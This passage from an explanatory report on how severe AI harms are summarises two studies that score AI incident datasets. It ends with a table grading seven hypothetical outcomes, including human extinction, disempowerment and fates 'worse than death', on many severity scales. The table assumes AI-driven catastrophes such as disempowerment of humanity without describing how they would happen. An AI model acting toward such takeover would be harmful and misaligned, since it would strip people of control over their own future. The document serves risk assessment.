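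Vei and colleagues applied AIH to 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The levels they used rank the people harmed, not the harm itself. The lowest of the nine groups is artists and content creators and the highest is the general public, so any harm to the public counts as more severe than any harm to an artist. AIH was highest for political and economic harms, at 0.85, and lowest for financial and business harms, at 0.51. Physical harms had an AIH of 0.73.

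These results barely changed when Vei and colleagues swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, and the highest and lowest categories stayed the same when they deleted 80 percent of the annotations. But the AIH for physical harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 between the most and least favourable orders. Vei and colleagues call their own order illustrative and leave users to choose another.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. For each incident, their version of the data has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, across ten kinds of harm. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once.

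To build a zonoid from a table, an analyst takes every possible set of rows and calculates the set's share of the rows and of each column's total. In the paper's example with five rows and two columns, one pair of rows makes up 2/5 of the rows, 12/19 of the first column and 17/29 of the second. These three fractions are the coordinates of a point. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all 32 points, and it is larger when a few rows account for most of the total.

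For the incident data, the rows are severity levels 1 to 5 and the columns are the numbers of direct, indirect and inferred ratings at each level. One of the paper's measures of concentration is

R = sum of distances ÷ (2 × d × n²)

where n is the number of levels, d is the number of columns, and the sum covers every ordered pair of levels. Each distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, after dividing every count by its column's average.

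Environmental harms had the highest R, at 0.461, and malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359. The order was reversed on AIH for direct harm, where malicious content was highest at 0.359 and environmental harms were lowest at 0.250.

R does not depend on the order of the levels. It would be 0.462 if every rating were at level 1, and the same if every rating were at level 5. R for environmental harms is within 0.001 of that figure because nearly all their ratings are at one level, and their AIH shows that this is level 1. Since that level also includes incidents with no reported harm, the high R probably reflects how rarely AI incidents damage the environment.

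Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, and they recommend considering AIH as well. Still, they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve more attention in planning. On these data, those categories include some of the harms that AI incidents cause least often.

### The seven outcomes on the main measures

The last table collects grades from the earlier sections. In the right-hand column, "<" means less severe than, "=" means a tie or a negligible difference, and "≤" means the outcomes may tie. A dash means no score. The right-hand column omits outcomes that have no score or whose score is too indefinite to rank.

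| Measure | 1. Payment attack | 2. Grid failure | 3. Pandemic | 4. Collapse | 5. Extinction | 6. Disempowerment | 7. Worse than death | Order of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death magnitude | – | 4.30 | 7.30 | 9.61 | 9.91 | – | – | 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| Bradford class | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 = 6 = 7 < 2 < 3 < 4 = 5 |
| Universal level, deaths | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 = 6 = 7 < 2 < 3 < 4 = 5 |
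| Universal level, money | 8 | 10 | 10 | – | – | 0 | – | 6 < 1 < 2 = 3 |
| Share killed | 0% | 0.00024% | 0.24% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 = 6 = 7 < 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| Survivor score | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.301 | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1 = 6 = 7 < 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| More than 10% dead in five years | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 = 2 = 3 = 6 = 7 < 4 = 5 |
| Share of a year's output lost | 0.02% | 0.9% | 13.5% | – | All, for good | A gain | – | 6 < 1 < 2 < 3 < 5 |
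| Deaths at $14.2 million, in trillions | 0 | 0.28 | 284 | 58,220 | 116,440 | 0 | 0 | 1 = 6 = 7 < 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| Playbook score | 69.9 | 81.4 | 89.4 | 97.1 | 100 | – | – | 1 < 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| What insurers could pay | $20 billion at most | About $70 billion | Available capital | Available capital | Nothing | Nothing | – | 5 = 6 < 1 < 2 < 3 = 4 |
| UK cyber category, by money | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – | 1 < 2 = 3 = 4 = 5 |
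| Five-level AI rating, highest level | 4 or 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 ≤ 2 = 3 = 4 = 5 = 6 = 7 |
| SB 53 threshold | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | 6 < 2 = 3 = 4 = 5 |
| UK risk register, deaths | – | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – | 2 < 3 = 4 = 5 |
| Bostrom's 2002 grid | Local, endurable | Local, endurable | Global, endurable | Global, endurable | X | X | X | 1 = 2 < 3 = 4 < 5 = 6 = 7 |
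| Bostrom's 2013 grid | Local, endurable | Local, endurable | Global, endurable | Global or wider, crushing | X | Unclear | X or hellish | 1 = 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 ≤ 7 |
| Time to regain the population | – | 3 hours | 4 months | 99 years | Never | – | – | 2 < 3 < 4 < 5 |
| Share of the future lost | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | 5% or 50% | 100% | Depends | Above 100% | 1 = 2 = 3 < 4 < 5 < 7 |
| Level of human agency | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | 5 = 6 |
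| Signed scale | Near 100 | Near 100 | Near 100 | 95 or 50 | 0 | Depends | Below 0 | 1 = 2 = 3 < 4 < 5 < 7 |
| Suffering axis, after a century | – | 2.6 | 5.6 | At least 7.9 | 8.2 | – | 11.9 | 2 < 3 < 5 < 7 |
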